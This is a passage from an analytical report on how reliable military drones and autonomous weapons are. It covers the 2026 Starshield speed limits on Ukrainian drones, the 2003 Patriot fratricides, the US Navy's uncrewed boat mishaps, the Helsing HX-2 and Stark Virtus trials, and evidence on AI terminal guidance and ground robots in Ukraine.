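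The limit mainly affected two kinds of mission. Ukraine's mid-range strike drones fly 50 to 200 kilometres to attack vehicles, depots and air defences, at roughly twice the permitted speed, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). A 100-kilometre flight takes 19 minutes at 320 km/h but 37 at 161 km/h, so Russian gunners have twice as long to shoot. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that one commander's unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71% below the previous month's average. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, although a single day's count can be misleading.

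The other missions were interceptions. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at 400 to 600 km/h, so an interceptor limited to 161 km/h can't catch one from behind. In September, Ukraine's air force was already stopping only about 60% of them, compared with more than 90% of the slower propeller-driven drones. The limit halted the use of 2,000 new Bars interceptors, one of which had just destroyed a Russian drone in a test. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained in a speech that Ukraine can't use aircraft instead near the front (UNN, *Starshield restrictions hinder the interception of Russian drones*).

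On 24 October the connection was stable again at more than 400 km/h, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine says restrictions on Starlink speed now lifted* (2026).

#### November and December 2026

The relief lasted less than three weeks. UA.News' *Starshield speed limits apply throughout Ukraine and along the front lines* quotes a Ukrainian diplomat in Washington as saying that the limits had returned gradually over several days. On 12 November Zelensky announced that a cap of 161 km/h again applied along the entire front and over Russian-occupied territory. Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, notes that American envoys were meeting Vladimir Putin at the time of the new slowdown.

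Fakti.bg's *Zelensky* summarises a BBC interview in which Zelensky said that normal speeds had returned over government-held territory by 26 November, but that the cap still applied at the front and over occupied land. A military source quoted a day later in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* said that it applied only over occupied land. Another source described very high losses on some strike missions and said that the military had cancelled others. The affected drones included the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms of explosives up to 700 kilometres.

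Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that speed restrictions remained, as LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reports. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, replied that Starlink was working as intended and that Starshield came under a separate defence contract that wasn't final. In October, however, Militarnyi had cited reports of an existing Starshield contract that ran until April 2027.

### Who ordered the limits

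Nobody has accepted responsibility. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any speed limit. SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that it had imposed no restrictions and blamed a technical issue. In November the company denied that anything had changed.

The American government's statements are inconsistent. Babel's *“Starshield” in Ukraine began operating at speeds of more than 161 kmph* reports that the White House called the October restrictions a "technical malfunction". President Donald Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had issued any directive. The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military* reports that he also hinted that Ukraine had a problem with the terms of service. Rubio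 said that Musk decides on Starlink's speed and access under a commercial contract, but Zelensky says Rubio told him that the government has more control over Starshield than SpaceX does.

In October, Zelensky said the US government gave the order and SpaceX carried it out. By mid-November he suspected SpaceX itself, according to National Herald's *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions could weaken Ukraine's energy defences ahead of winter*.

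Journalists' anonymous sources also disagree about who was behind the October order. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, while a senior American official denied that the president had requested it, Military Times reported. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Musk gave the order, and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to him. UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026) adds that the Journal's sources differed on whether Trump knew beforehand. Both versions could be true if somebody in the White House asked for the limit and Musk agreed.

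The Wall Street Journal later reported that Trump had told Musk on 21 October to lift the limit, but Trump denied speaking to Musk about it. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened an investigation on 23 October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield operations restored to speeds of more than 400 km/h*.

The evidence that somebody imposed the limit deliberately is much better than the evidence about who did. Enikos' *Ουκρανία* reports that Ukrainian specialists drove terminals through European Union countries and found that they worked at 180 km/h. This rules out a general fault in the terminals, though not a wrongly configured setting for Ukraine. A software glitch is also a poor explanation, because the cap came back in November at exactly 100 miles per hour and then stayed in place over occupied territory. In October, a Ukrainian drone specialist quoted by Militarnyi had still thought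 a glitch was possible.

### The drones that were unaffected

The limit hardly affected short-range attack drones, because their operators steer them by radio over distances of about 15 kilometres. Stationary terminals, such as those at command posts, also kept working. The makers of the Sting interceptor said that the limit didn't affect it when it was launched from the ground, because its terminals don't move.

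The limit also did not disrupt Ukraine's attacks on refineries inside Russia, because Ukrainian forces have no Starlink service there. The US government had been pressing Ukraine to stop those attacks. If the limit was meant to block them technically, it affected the wrong drones, although it may still have worked as a threat.

These long-range attacks show that a drone can reach a distant target without Starlink, at least when the target is fixed, like a refinery. A mid-range drone is often used against moving trucks, so either a person has to find the truck in live video or onboard software has to recognise it. Onboard AI could therefore replace the link much more easily for some missions than for others.

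A ground supply robot that travels at 15 km/h would stay below even the lowest reported speed threshold, so it could have used Starshield throughout October. But a complete cut-off like the one Russia suffered in February would stop the robot if it depended on satellite control.

Ukrainian companies have started to design drones around the limit. TechRadar describes the Ptashka-17, unveiled on 1 December, which is controlled entirely over Starlink and flies at up to 140 km/h. That speed is below the current cap, but the 72 km/h limit that some units met in October would cut the drone's connection at full speed. Ukraine also used an Israeli satellite service in November to attack a bridge between Russia and Crimea, but the service needs specialist operators. The European Union's network isn't due until 2029. Kuragina concludes that the most realistic alternative is to combine several communication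 channels with more autonomous drones.

### What onboard autonomy would have cured

| Cause of the failure | How long it lasted | What onboard autonomy could have done | What else could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings around the Uran-9 | Up to a minute 17 times; up to 90 minutes twice | Driven back to better reception, but not repaired the gun, suspension or sights | Relays and trials in a town |
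| Overloaded network in the Navy's April tests | Not reported | Reduced the data each vehicle sent | More capacity or less video |
| Starlink outage in the Navy's August test | Almost an hour | Continued with orders the boats already had | A second, independent network |
| Deliberate limits on Starshield | Ten days in October; about three weeks by early December | Flown to fixed targets, and to moving ones if it could recognise them | A second supplier; radio at short range |

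How much autonomy a robot needs depends on how long the link is gone. Simple software like Romaniak and Levus's, which bridges gaps of a few seconds, might also have coped with most of the Uran-9's short losses. A boat that loses its link for an hour must be able to avoid traffic and deal with a breakdown alone. If the link is restricted for weeks, there is no point in waiting for the signal to return.

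Starshield terminals still worked below the speed cap, so a drone could have flown itself at full speed for most of the route and slowed down only when its operator needed to look, provided that the terminal reconnected quickly. Flying the route this way takes much less onboard AI than finding and choosing a truck. The drone would still have been slow and exposed near its target, unless terminal guidance took over for the final approach. Interceptors couldn't have done this, since they need their speed during the chase.

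Alternative links would have solved several of these problems without new AI. In August 2025, a second network that shared no software with Starlink might have kept the Navy's boats moving. But each extra link costs money, and an enemy may be able to jam it. The case for onboard autonomy therefore gets stronger as outages become longer and more frequent.

Onboard AI can also depend on a supplier. Military Times cites the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic as a warning about relying on one provider. A program stored on a drone can keep running after its maker withdraws, unless the maker has built in a remote lock. But the army could lose the updates it would need if the program met conditions it couldn't handle.

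## Cases in which autonomous weapons failed in early use

The best-documented case of weapon software failing in conditions it couldn't handle comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles by radar and fire interceptors at them, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The battery's computer classified each object on the radar, and the crew mainly supervised the computer, though they could refuse to fire. So although a Patriot battery isn't a robot, the case is a test of supervised autonomy in a weapon. The Patriot had been in service since the early 1980s, but the setting in 2003 was new.

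### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that over 30 days the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped at least eight. Their operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained the crews to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check each target, but in those 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

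Because there were so few real targets, even a very rare error made up a large share of engagements. Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, points out that they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%. The software could therefore have become much more dangerous to its own side without becoming less accurate.

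The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an automatic radio query, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, but got no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

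The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked a direct link to headquarters, not that a machine made the decision alone.

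According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the missile crew had followed procedure.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two may be timing different parts of the sequence. In ten seconds, a crew can hardly question the computer's classification, so human approval becomes a formality. In a minute, a crew with the right training could at least have checked with the neighbouring battery.

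Better communication doesn't always help, though. On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how the matching reports made all three crews more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The agreement between the three sites was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Three independent errors of this kind would be very unlikely, but the sites used the same kind of system and shared their conclusions.

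### Known faults that stayed in the system

Testing had already found these problems to a large extent. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war showed the Patriot's software misclassifying objects. Engineers didn't fully fix this, and instructors didn't teach crews about it. The army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but never tested whether they could. The transponder system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

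The accidents are therefore a poor example of unforeseen failures. At most, nobody foresaw that broad criteria, a dead transponder, missing codes and missing equipment would coincide within a minute or less. That combination fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents, but fixing any one of several known faults might have prevented it.

Britain's inquiry led to specific corrections, such as checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure. American engineers wrote new Patriot software to deal with the problems seen in Iraq. When the army tested it in 2006, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test crews' training had also left them below the required standard, which made the software harder to judge. Those who later asked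 to release it to units mostly ignored these problems.

Hawley's laboratory had recommended changes to training, so it had some interest in finding the old training inadequate. But Hawley also blames the laboratory's own human-performance specialists for missing the problem for 20 years. If the account is right, a war, three deaths and several inquiries weren't enough to make the system reliable within three years. Engineers and commanders can learn from a failure where a fault is, but someone still has to fund the repair and test it.

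Automation contributed to both shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board recommended more human control. But people make the same kind of mistake. In a third incident in the same war, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

### Boats that stalled and collided

The US Navy's trials of uncrewed boats in 2025 had several failures besides the Starlink outage that left two dozen boats adrift. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat had stalled during a test off California in July, and a second boat had run into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two competing American manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks before the collision, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

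A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

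In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats had malfunctioned in another Navy test that May, this time while using software from Anduril, an American defence company. Sailors warned of a risk to life. Anduril said such problems are normal in weapons development and didn't reveal a basic flaw in its technology.

The combination of products was probably more of a new element in these tests than the sea. A boat from one company had to exchange commands with software from another, and each could process the other's commands incorrectly even if it had worked in its maker's own trials. In a group, a boat that stops also becomes an obstacle for the next one. If software was steering the boat that hit the stalled one, it failed to avoid a hazard that any navigator would have anticipated.

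These accidents are more closely tied to autonomy than most others in this section, because the faulty exchanges involved the autonomy software. But they happened in trials, which exist to find such faults, and to that extent Anduril's defence is reasonable. It would be more convincing with figures on how often the same fault recurred after a repair.

### The HX-2 in Ukraine

Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes a 12-kilogram strike drone called the HX-2, with a stated range of up to 100 kilometres. It is a loitering munition: it can stay in the air looking for targets until a person decides whether to attack. According to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*, the design called for AI that would navigate en route, recognise targets by sight and steer the final approach, but the drones Ukraine tested lacked some of these functions.

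Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that trials of the German company Helsing's drones in Ukraine had gone badly. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises several investigations, says that only 25% of the drones managed to take off in front-line tests by a Ukrainian drone unit. Three people blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) adds that jamming cut the links between drones and operators, and that Germany, which pays for the drones, planned no further order until Ukraine showed interest. Some of this information came from a presentation by a unit in the German defence ministry. According to Kyiv Post, a ministry spokeswoman said that the ministry's management hadn't reviewed or approved the presentation.

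Politico's *Germany is betting big on killer drones* (2026) then reported that the HX-2 had reached its target in five of 14 missions. According to the German ministry's data, most of the failures were due to technical problems, including unstable video and limits in acquiring targets, rather than Russian countermeasures. This conflicts somewhat with Bloomberg's account of jamming, although an operator who loses the picture may not know whether jamming or a technical fault is to blame.

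The two figures must come from different sets of attempts, because a quarter of 14 is fewer than the five drones that hit. If all 14 drones had taken off, and both rates applied to the same fleet, only about 9% of launch attempts would end in a hit, and an army would need about eleven drones for each hit.

Helsing disputed most of this. It said it didn't know of the presentation and denied that many drones failed on take-off. Helsing (2026) said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted more than 1,000 additional drones. It also said that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use and listed it in a central ordering system, and that the company was delivering several hundred drones a month. Those deliveries may have included an older model, the HF-1, with which Helsing's contract for Ukraine began. Helsing also cited hit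 rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It told Politico that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, which it argued was too few for reliable conclusions.

### What 14 attempts can establish

A common way to work out how much a small sample shows is to ask which true hit rates, p, would make the observed result unsurprising. For five hits in 14, the limits at 95% confidence are the two values of p that satisfy

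5/14 − p = ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 14)

Helsing is right that 14 attempts can't establish the drone's hit rate, because five hits in 14 are consistent with true rates from about 16% to 61% (the 95% confidence interval). But 14 attempts are enough to rule out the performance seen on test ranges. If the true rate at the front had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 attempts would have been about 1 in 800,000.

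Like the 3/n rule, this assumes independent attempts. These drones probably shared software, faults and inexperienced operators, so the real range is probably wider.

The table applies the same formula to other trials of the HX-2 and of the Virtus, a competing drone from the German company Stark.

| Trial | Hits | True hit rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| HX-2, German army range, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 82–100% |
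| HX-2, Ukrainian front, reported January 2026 | 5 of 14 | 16–61% |
| HX-2, exercise in Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 | 66–97% |
| Virtus, Germany and Kenya, autumn 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0–49% |

The perfect German score comes from leaked results that UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, repeated. American and British soldiers ran the Lithuanian test under jamming, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said the drone could find and track targets with onboard computer vision and "fly even under jamming", as quoted in Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*.

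The range for the front doesn't overlap with the range for either of the other HX-2 trials, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Helsing may have fixed the worst faults by spring, which would be an example of reliability growth. Or the exercise may have been easier than the front, since friendly jamming crews have no reason to keep changing their methods. Later combat results would help to distinguish between these explanations. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put their success rate at about 80% of launched drones, according to draftidf.co.il's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. But they gave this figure in a Ukrainian state video, and "launched" could exclude drones that failed to leave the catapult.

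Germany bought the drone despite its bad results in Ukraine. The purchase Politico described covered 4,350 drones for €267.7 million. Sacra, a research site for investors, puts the February 2026 award at €269 million and says a parliamentary committee capped spending at €1 billion per manufacturer. Parliament also attached a more useful condition, that the army may buy drones in series only after they pass qualification. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) explains that, as a result, the firm orders by November covered only the munitions needed for testing. Ukraine's orders were still on hold at the time of the Lithuanian exercise.

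The Ukrainian trial was not a clean test of onboard autonomy, because the terminal guidance software had not been installed. A faulty catapult stops a drone whether a person or software is steering it, and unstable video is a weakness of remote control. The missing software may even have caused some of the losses, because a drone without working terminal guidance needs its operator's video until the end of its flight. The trial is better evidence of the problems with selling an unfinished product than of machines making bad decisions.

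### Four misses and a pass

Stark's Virtus better fits the pattern of early failure followed by correction. The Jerusalem Post reported that the drone missed twice in a German army test in autumn 2025 and twice more within days at a British exercise in Kenya. DroneXL (2026) reported that one drone missed by more than 150 metres and crashed in a wood, and that another's battery caught fire on impact. Stark called the setback "an integral part of trialling and developing new technology".

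The Virtus and HX-2 attack drones both passed German trials with live warheads in 2026. Großwald dates the Virtus trial to the end of August, while Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, places both trials in the week of 9 November. The German army plans to start equipping its armoured brigade in Lithuania with such drones in 2027.

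The German procurement office published neither the number of shots nor the success rates, so it is hard to say how much the Virtus improved. Three hits in three shots, for example, would still be consistent with a true hit rate of 44%. Höller adds that the trials concentrated on the final approach and the warhead. They therefore provided little evidence of how well either drone navigates or recognises a target in unfamiliar terrain, where onboard AI would matter most.

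The Virtus failed on a test range, before any soldier depended on it, so testing can reveal some failures before a weapon is used in war. But range tests can also miss problems. The HX-2 reportedly hit every target on a German range and then performed badly at the front.

### What case reports leave out

Journalists are more likely to report a stalled boat or a missed target than a completed patrol. If 20 of 100 trials fail, and journalists hear about every failure but only one success in ten, they will report 20 failures and eight successes, and a reader would conclude that 71% of trials fail. Companies create the opposite bias when they choose which trials to publicise. Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens, but they can't show how often unless somebody also counts the successes, as the Defense Science Board did for the Patriot.

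Most people who talk about these trials have something to gain. Helsing and Stark compete for the same German contracts, so a leak about one helps the other. The Ukrainian government wants weapons and good relations with Germany, and officials who backed a purchase want it to look sound. The British inquiry into the Tornado deserves more trust because its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses, and they found faults on their own side as well as in the Patriot. Even so, the Defense Science Board warned that the data were often insufficient to identify the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

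It is hardest to tell whether autonomy was to blame when a failure had several causes. A rough test is whether each fault would still have done harm with a person at the controls.

| Fault | With a person at the controls |
|---|---|
| The Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles | Less harm, if the person had time and a good view of the airspace |
| The Tornado's dead transponder | Similar risk, since a person also relies on the reply |
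| Boats and autonomy software misreading each other | Probably less harm, with fewer programs to connect |
| The HX-2's catapult | Same harm |
| The HX-2's unstable video | More harm, because the operator would need the picture throughout |
| The Virtus's burning battery | Same harm |

Human control would clearly reduce only two of the six faults, and in the Patriot's case a person already had the final say. These judgements are rough, and six faults chosen by availability aren't a fair sample. A proper comparison would need armed forces to record every launch, including the uneventful ones, with the software version, who or what was steering, and the cause of each loss.

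## Observations from the war in Ukraine

Neither army in Ukraine publishes records of that kind, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, manufacturers and accounts of single attacks. But both armies use drones heavily. In *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), a public discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Samuel Bendett estimated that Ukraine had used about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and Russia probably up to 4 million. At that scale soldiers soon drop equipment that doesn't help them, so the equipment they still use after years of fighting is evidence of what works.

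### Software for the last kilometre

The most common onboard AI in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which soldiers often call target lock. It takes over only at the end of an attack. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. Both armies have worked on terminal guidance since at least mid-2023, and Ukraine wanted to stop losing drones that lost their signal before reaching the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

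Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, explains why a short stretch of autonomy matters. Russian troops often protect a valuable vehicle or gun with a portable jammer that reaches 200 to 300 metres. In combat, target recognition worked from about a kilometre away, so the pilot could hand control to the drone before it entered the jammed area. At 80 km/h, a drone crosses 300 metres in less than 14 seconds.

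Target lock also helps when nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal of a low-flying drone, and Bondar reports that pilots cope with delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Satellite links can also fail during an attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that steep dives can turn the antenna of the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, away from the Starlink satellite. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN published his remarks in the summer of 2026.

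Some drones also navigate by themselves, comparing their camera view with stored satellite images to work out where they are and correct their course. This replaces both GPS and a pilot on the way. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone does this along a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. Bondar reports that it carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, but that a person still did most of the steering on the final approach. FPV pilots do the reverse, flying out by hand and letting the software finish. Where onboard AI belongs in a mission therefore depends on where the link is weakest and where judgement matters most.

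A drone that finds its target by matching images needs a clear view. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a trial in which one drone photographed a car and a second, cheaper drone had to find it from the pictures. Light rain blurred the second drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car without its operators intervening. In a war, the enemy could have shot it down during that delay.

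People still choose most targets. Zhluktenko said that every system then on the battlefield had a human largely in control. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) also describes drones that pilots fly by hand until software takes over for the last part of the flight.

### From 15% to 75%?

Bondar's study for CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

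The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures, but they may all have been repeating a number that circulates in the industry. The number of drones needed per target isn't independent evidence, because it follows from the hit rate. A unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate (1 / 0.12) and about 1.3 at 75%.

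The standard of success is also loose. Soldiers expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot a good pilot would aim for. Bondar also found that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so software that reached 75% would roughly double their rate rather than multiply it by five. Beginners gain more, and they can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day.

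The hit rate also depends on which drones the interviewees counted. Suppose 50 of 100 guided drones crash, lose their link or find nothing before the pilot can mark a target, and the software then guides 80% of the rest to a hit. The maker could truthfully report a rate of 80%, although only 40 of the 100 launches ended in a hit. Comparing that 80% with a rate per launch for unguided drones would make the guided drones look twice as successful as they were.

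In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If the army gave these drones to its best units or kept them for suitable targets, the same software would perform worse in the rest of the fleet.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, later told the Kyiv Independent that hit rates in one brigade had risen from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results. This is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the seller, whose company was among those Bondar had interviewed. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

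Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. He seems to have meant drones in general. If so, his comment is consistent with the low hit rates for unguided drones, and the advantage of target lock could grow even if the software never improved. The HX-2's five hits in 14 missions can't be used to check the estimate either, because its terminal guidance wasn't installed.

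There is better evidence that target lock works at all. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot from Ukraine's 58th Brigade describes a tank that could not have been hit without it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that Russian forces intercepted video of another Ukrainian drone locking on and continuing after it lost its signal. The Russian side had no commercial reason to make a Ukrainian product look good. Still, each example is a single attack, and nobody has much reason to circulate footage of a lock that failed.

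Widespread use doesn't confirm the 70–80% figure, because even a much smaller gain would pay for the software. FPV drones cost roughly $200 to $1,000, and Azhnyuk's module costs about $70. With a $500 drone and a hit rate of 15%, each hit costs about $3,300. If the module raised that rate to only 30%, each hit would cost $1,900.

Figures from interested parties can show that a technique works in combat and roughly whether it improves or worsens results, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is. They deserve more trust when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a commander who relies on AI drones lists their mistakes. An army could measure the effect with a small trial. If one unit launched 20 drones with target lock and 20 without, on the same days and against similar targets, hit rates of 75% and 15% would give about 15 hits and three hits. At the 15% rate, the chance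 of eight or more hits from 20 drones would be under 1%.

### The attack on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, one of them in Irkutsk, 4,300 kilometres away. Agents had reportedly smuggled dozens of FPV drones into Russia on trucks and placed them near the bases, where pilots in Ukraine controlled them remotely. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged up to 41 aircraft, with estimates of the cost ranging from $2 billion to $7 billion.

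UNIAN reports that, according to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. We can't tell how much of the damage to credit to the software without knowing how many drones did this. The software would hardly have mattered if three drones out of a hundred lost their signal, but it could have saved the raid from disaster if fifty did.

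The attack was also close to an ideal case for onboard AI. Parked bombers are large, don't move and look much the same from one day to the next. The planners had reportedly prepared for a year and a half, and people had chosen the targets long before the launch. The attack is good evidence for using modest onboard autonomy when a drone loses its link, but little evidence of how AI would perform in unfamiliar places. It was also unusual for its time. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

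### A cable instead of an algorithm

Ukrainian engineers also countered jamming without AI, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as the drone flies. Bondar presented this at the CSIS event as the much simpler solution. The cable gives a better picture than radio, and manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres.

The main drawback is the weight of the cable, which reduces how much explosive the drone can carry. The drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight.

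Simpler fibre-optic drones dominated the battlefield while units waited for AI to improve, according to *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis. This weakens the argument that jamming makes onboard AI necessary, because one of the most successful responses to severe jamming was a better form of teleoperation.

Getting into position near the front is also dangerous for the crew. One pilot told CEPA that vehicles leave supplies some distance from the launch position because enemy drones are always overhead, and that the crew then walks 5 to 7 kilometres. A drone that flew itself could spare some crews that journey if they could launch it from further back.

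### Ground robots at work

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 100,000 missions at a rate of about 410 a day, War on the Rocks reports. In the first five months of 2026, the number of military units using such robots rose from 117 to 230. Over a year, the 3rd Assault Brigade increased its robotic deliveries from 30 to 300 tons a month.

In that brigade, about 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) gives a much lower figure for supply and evacuation, nearly 47% of all Ukrainian ground-robot missions up to then. The brigade may not be typical, or the two counts may use different categories. Ukraine verifies missions digitally, but units earn points for them that they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to favour tasks that earn points.

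Remote driving over rough ground is slow. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier from behind mined and exposed ground. The trip took 12 hours, more than a full working day of operator time. The robot averaged 2 km/h, although such robots can reach 15 km/h. An enemy drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

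Trees, hills and ruins block a ground robot's route and weaken the radio signal to its antenna, which is close to the ground. Crews switch between radio, Starlink, cables and relays on flying drones as conditions change. A vehicle that works in a town may fail in dense woodland. Starlink avoids obstacles on the ground between operator and robot, but its upload capacity is often too small for continuous video from armed robots, even without interference. Since mid-2026 Russia has also used special equipment to jam the frequencies of Starlink terminals.

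Ground robot losses are heavy. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. In one rescue, six robots failed to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and a seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre mission. One robot in seven succeeded, but the result looks very good given what would otherwise have happened to several rescue teams.

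Bondar called shooting the least used function of Ukrainian ground robots in 2025, because it is hard to aim from an unsteady vehicle on uneven ground. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted aiming on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. These operations show that soldiers can stay out of an assault even if the robots are not autonomous.

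### One operator, one machine

After more than four years of full-scale war, each additional drone still generally needs another operator, according to War on the Rocks. The head of Ark Robotics, which makes military robots, estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Most "autonomous" ground robots follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles.

Ukraine has grown its ground robot fleet anyway. If an average ground mission took four hours of driving, 410 missions a day would occupy about 205 drivers on eight-hour shifts, fewer than one for each of the 230 units. The real number of people needed must be much higher, since crews also plan, load, repair and wait. But the estimate suggests that driving time alone hasn't yet limited the fleet. It would become a serious limit if Ukraine wanted ten times as many missions.

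Long-range drones also need people, though few of them steer the aircraft by hand. A Lyutyi operator told Bondar that each mission comes with a 15- to 20-page plan, which includes satellite images, details of air defences and a minute-by-minute schedule. Onboard navigation reduces piloting time, but analysts and intelligence officers still have to produce the plan.

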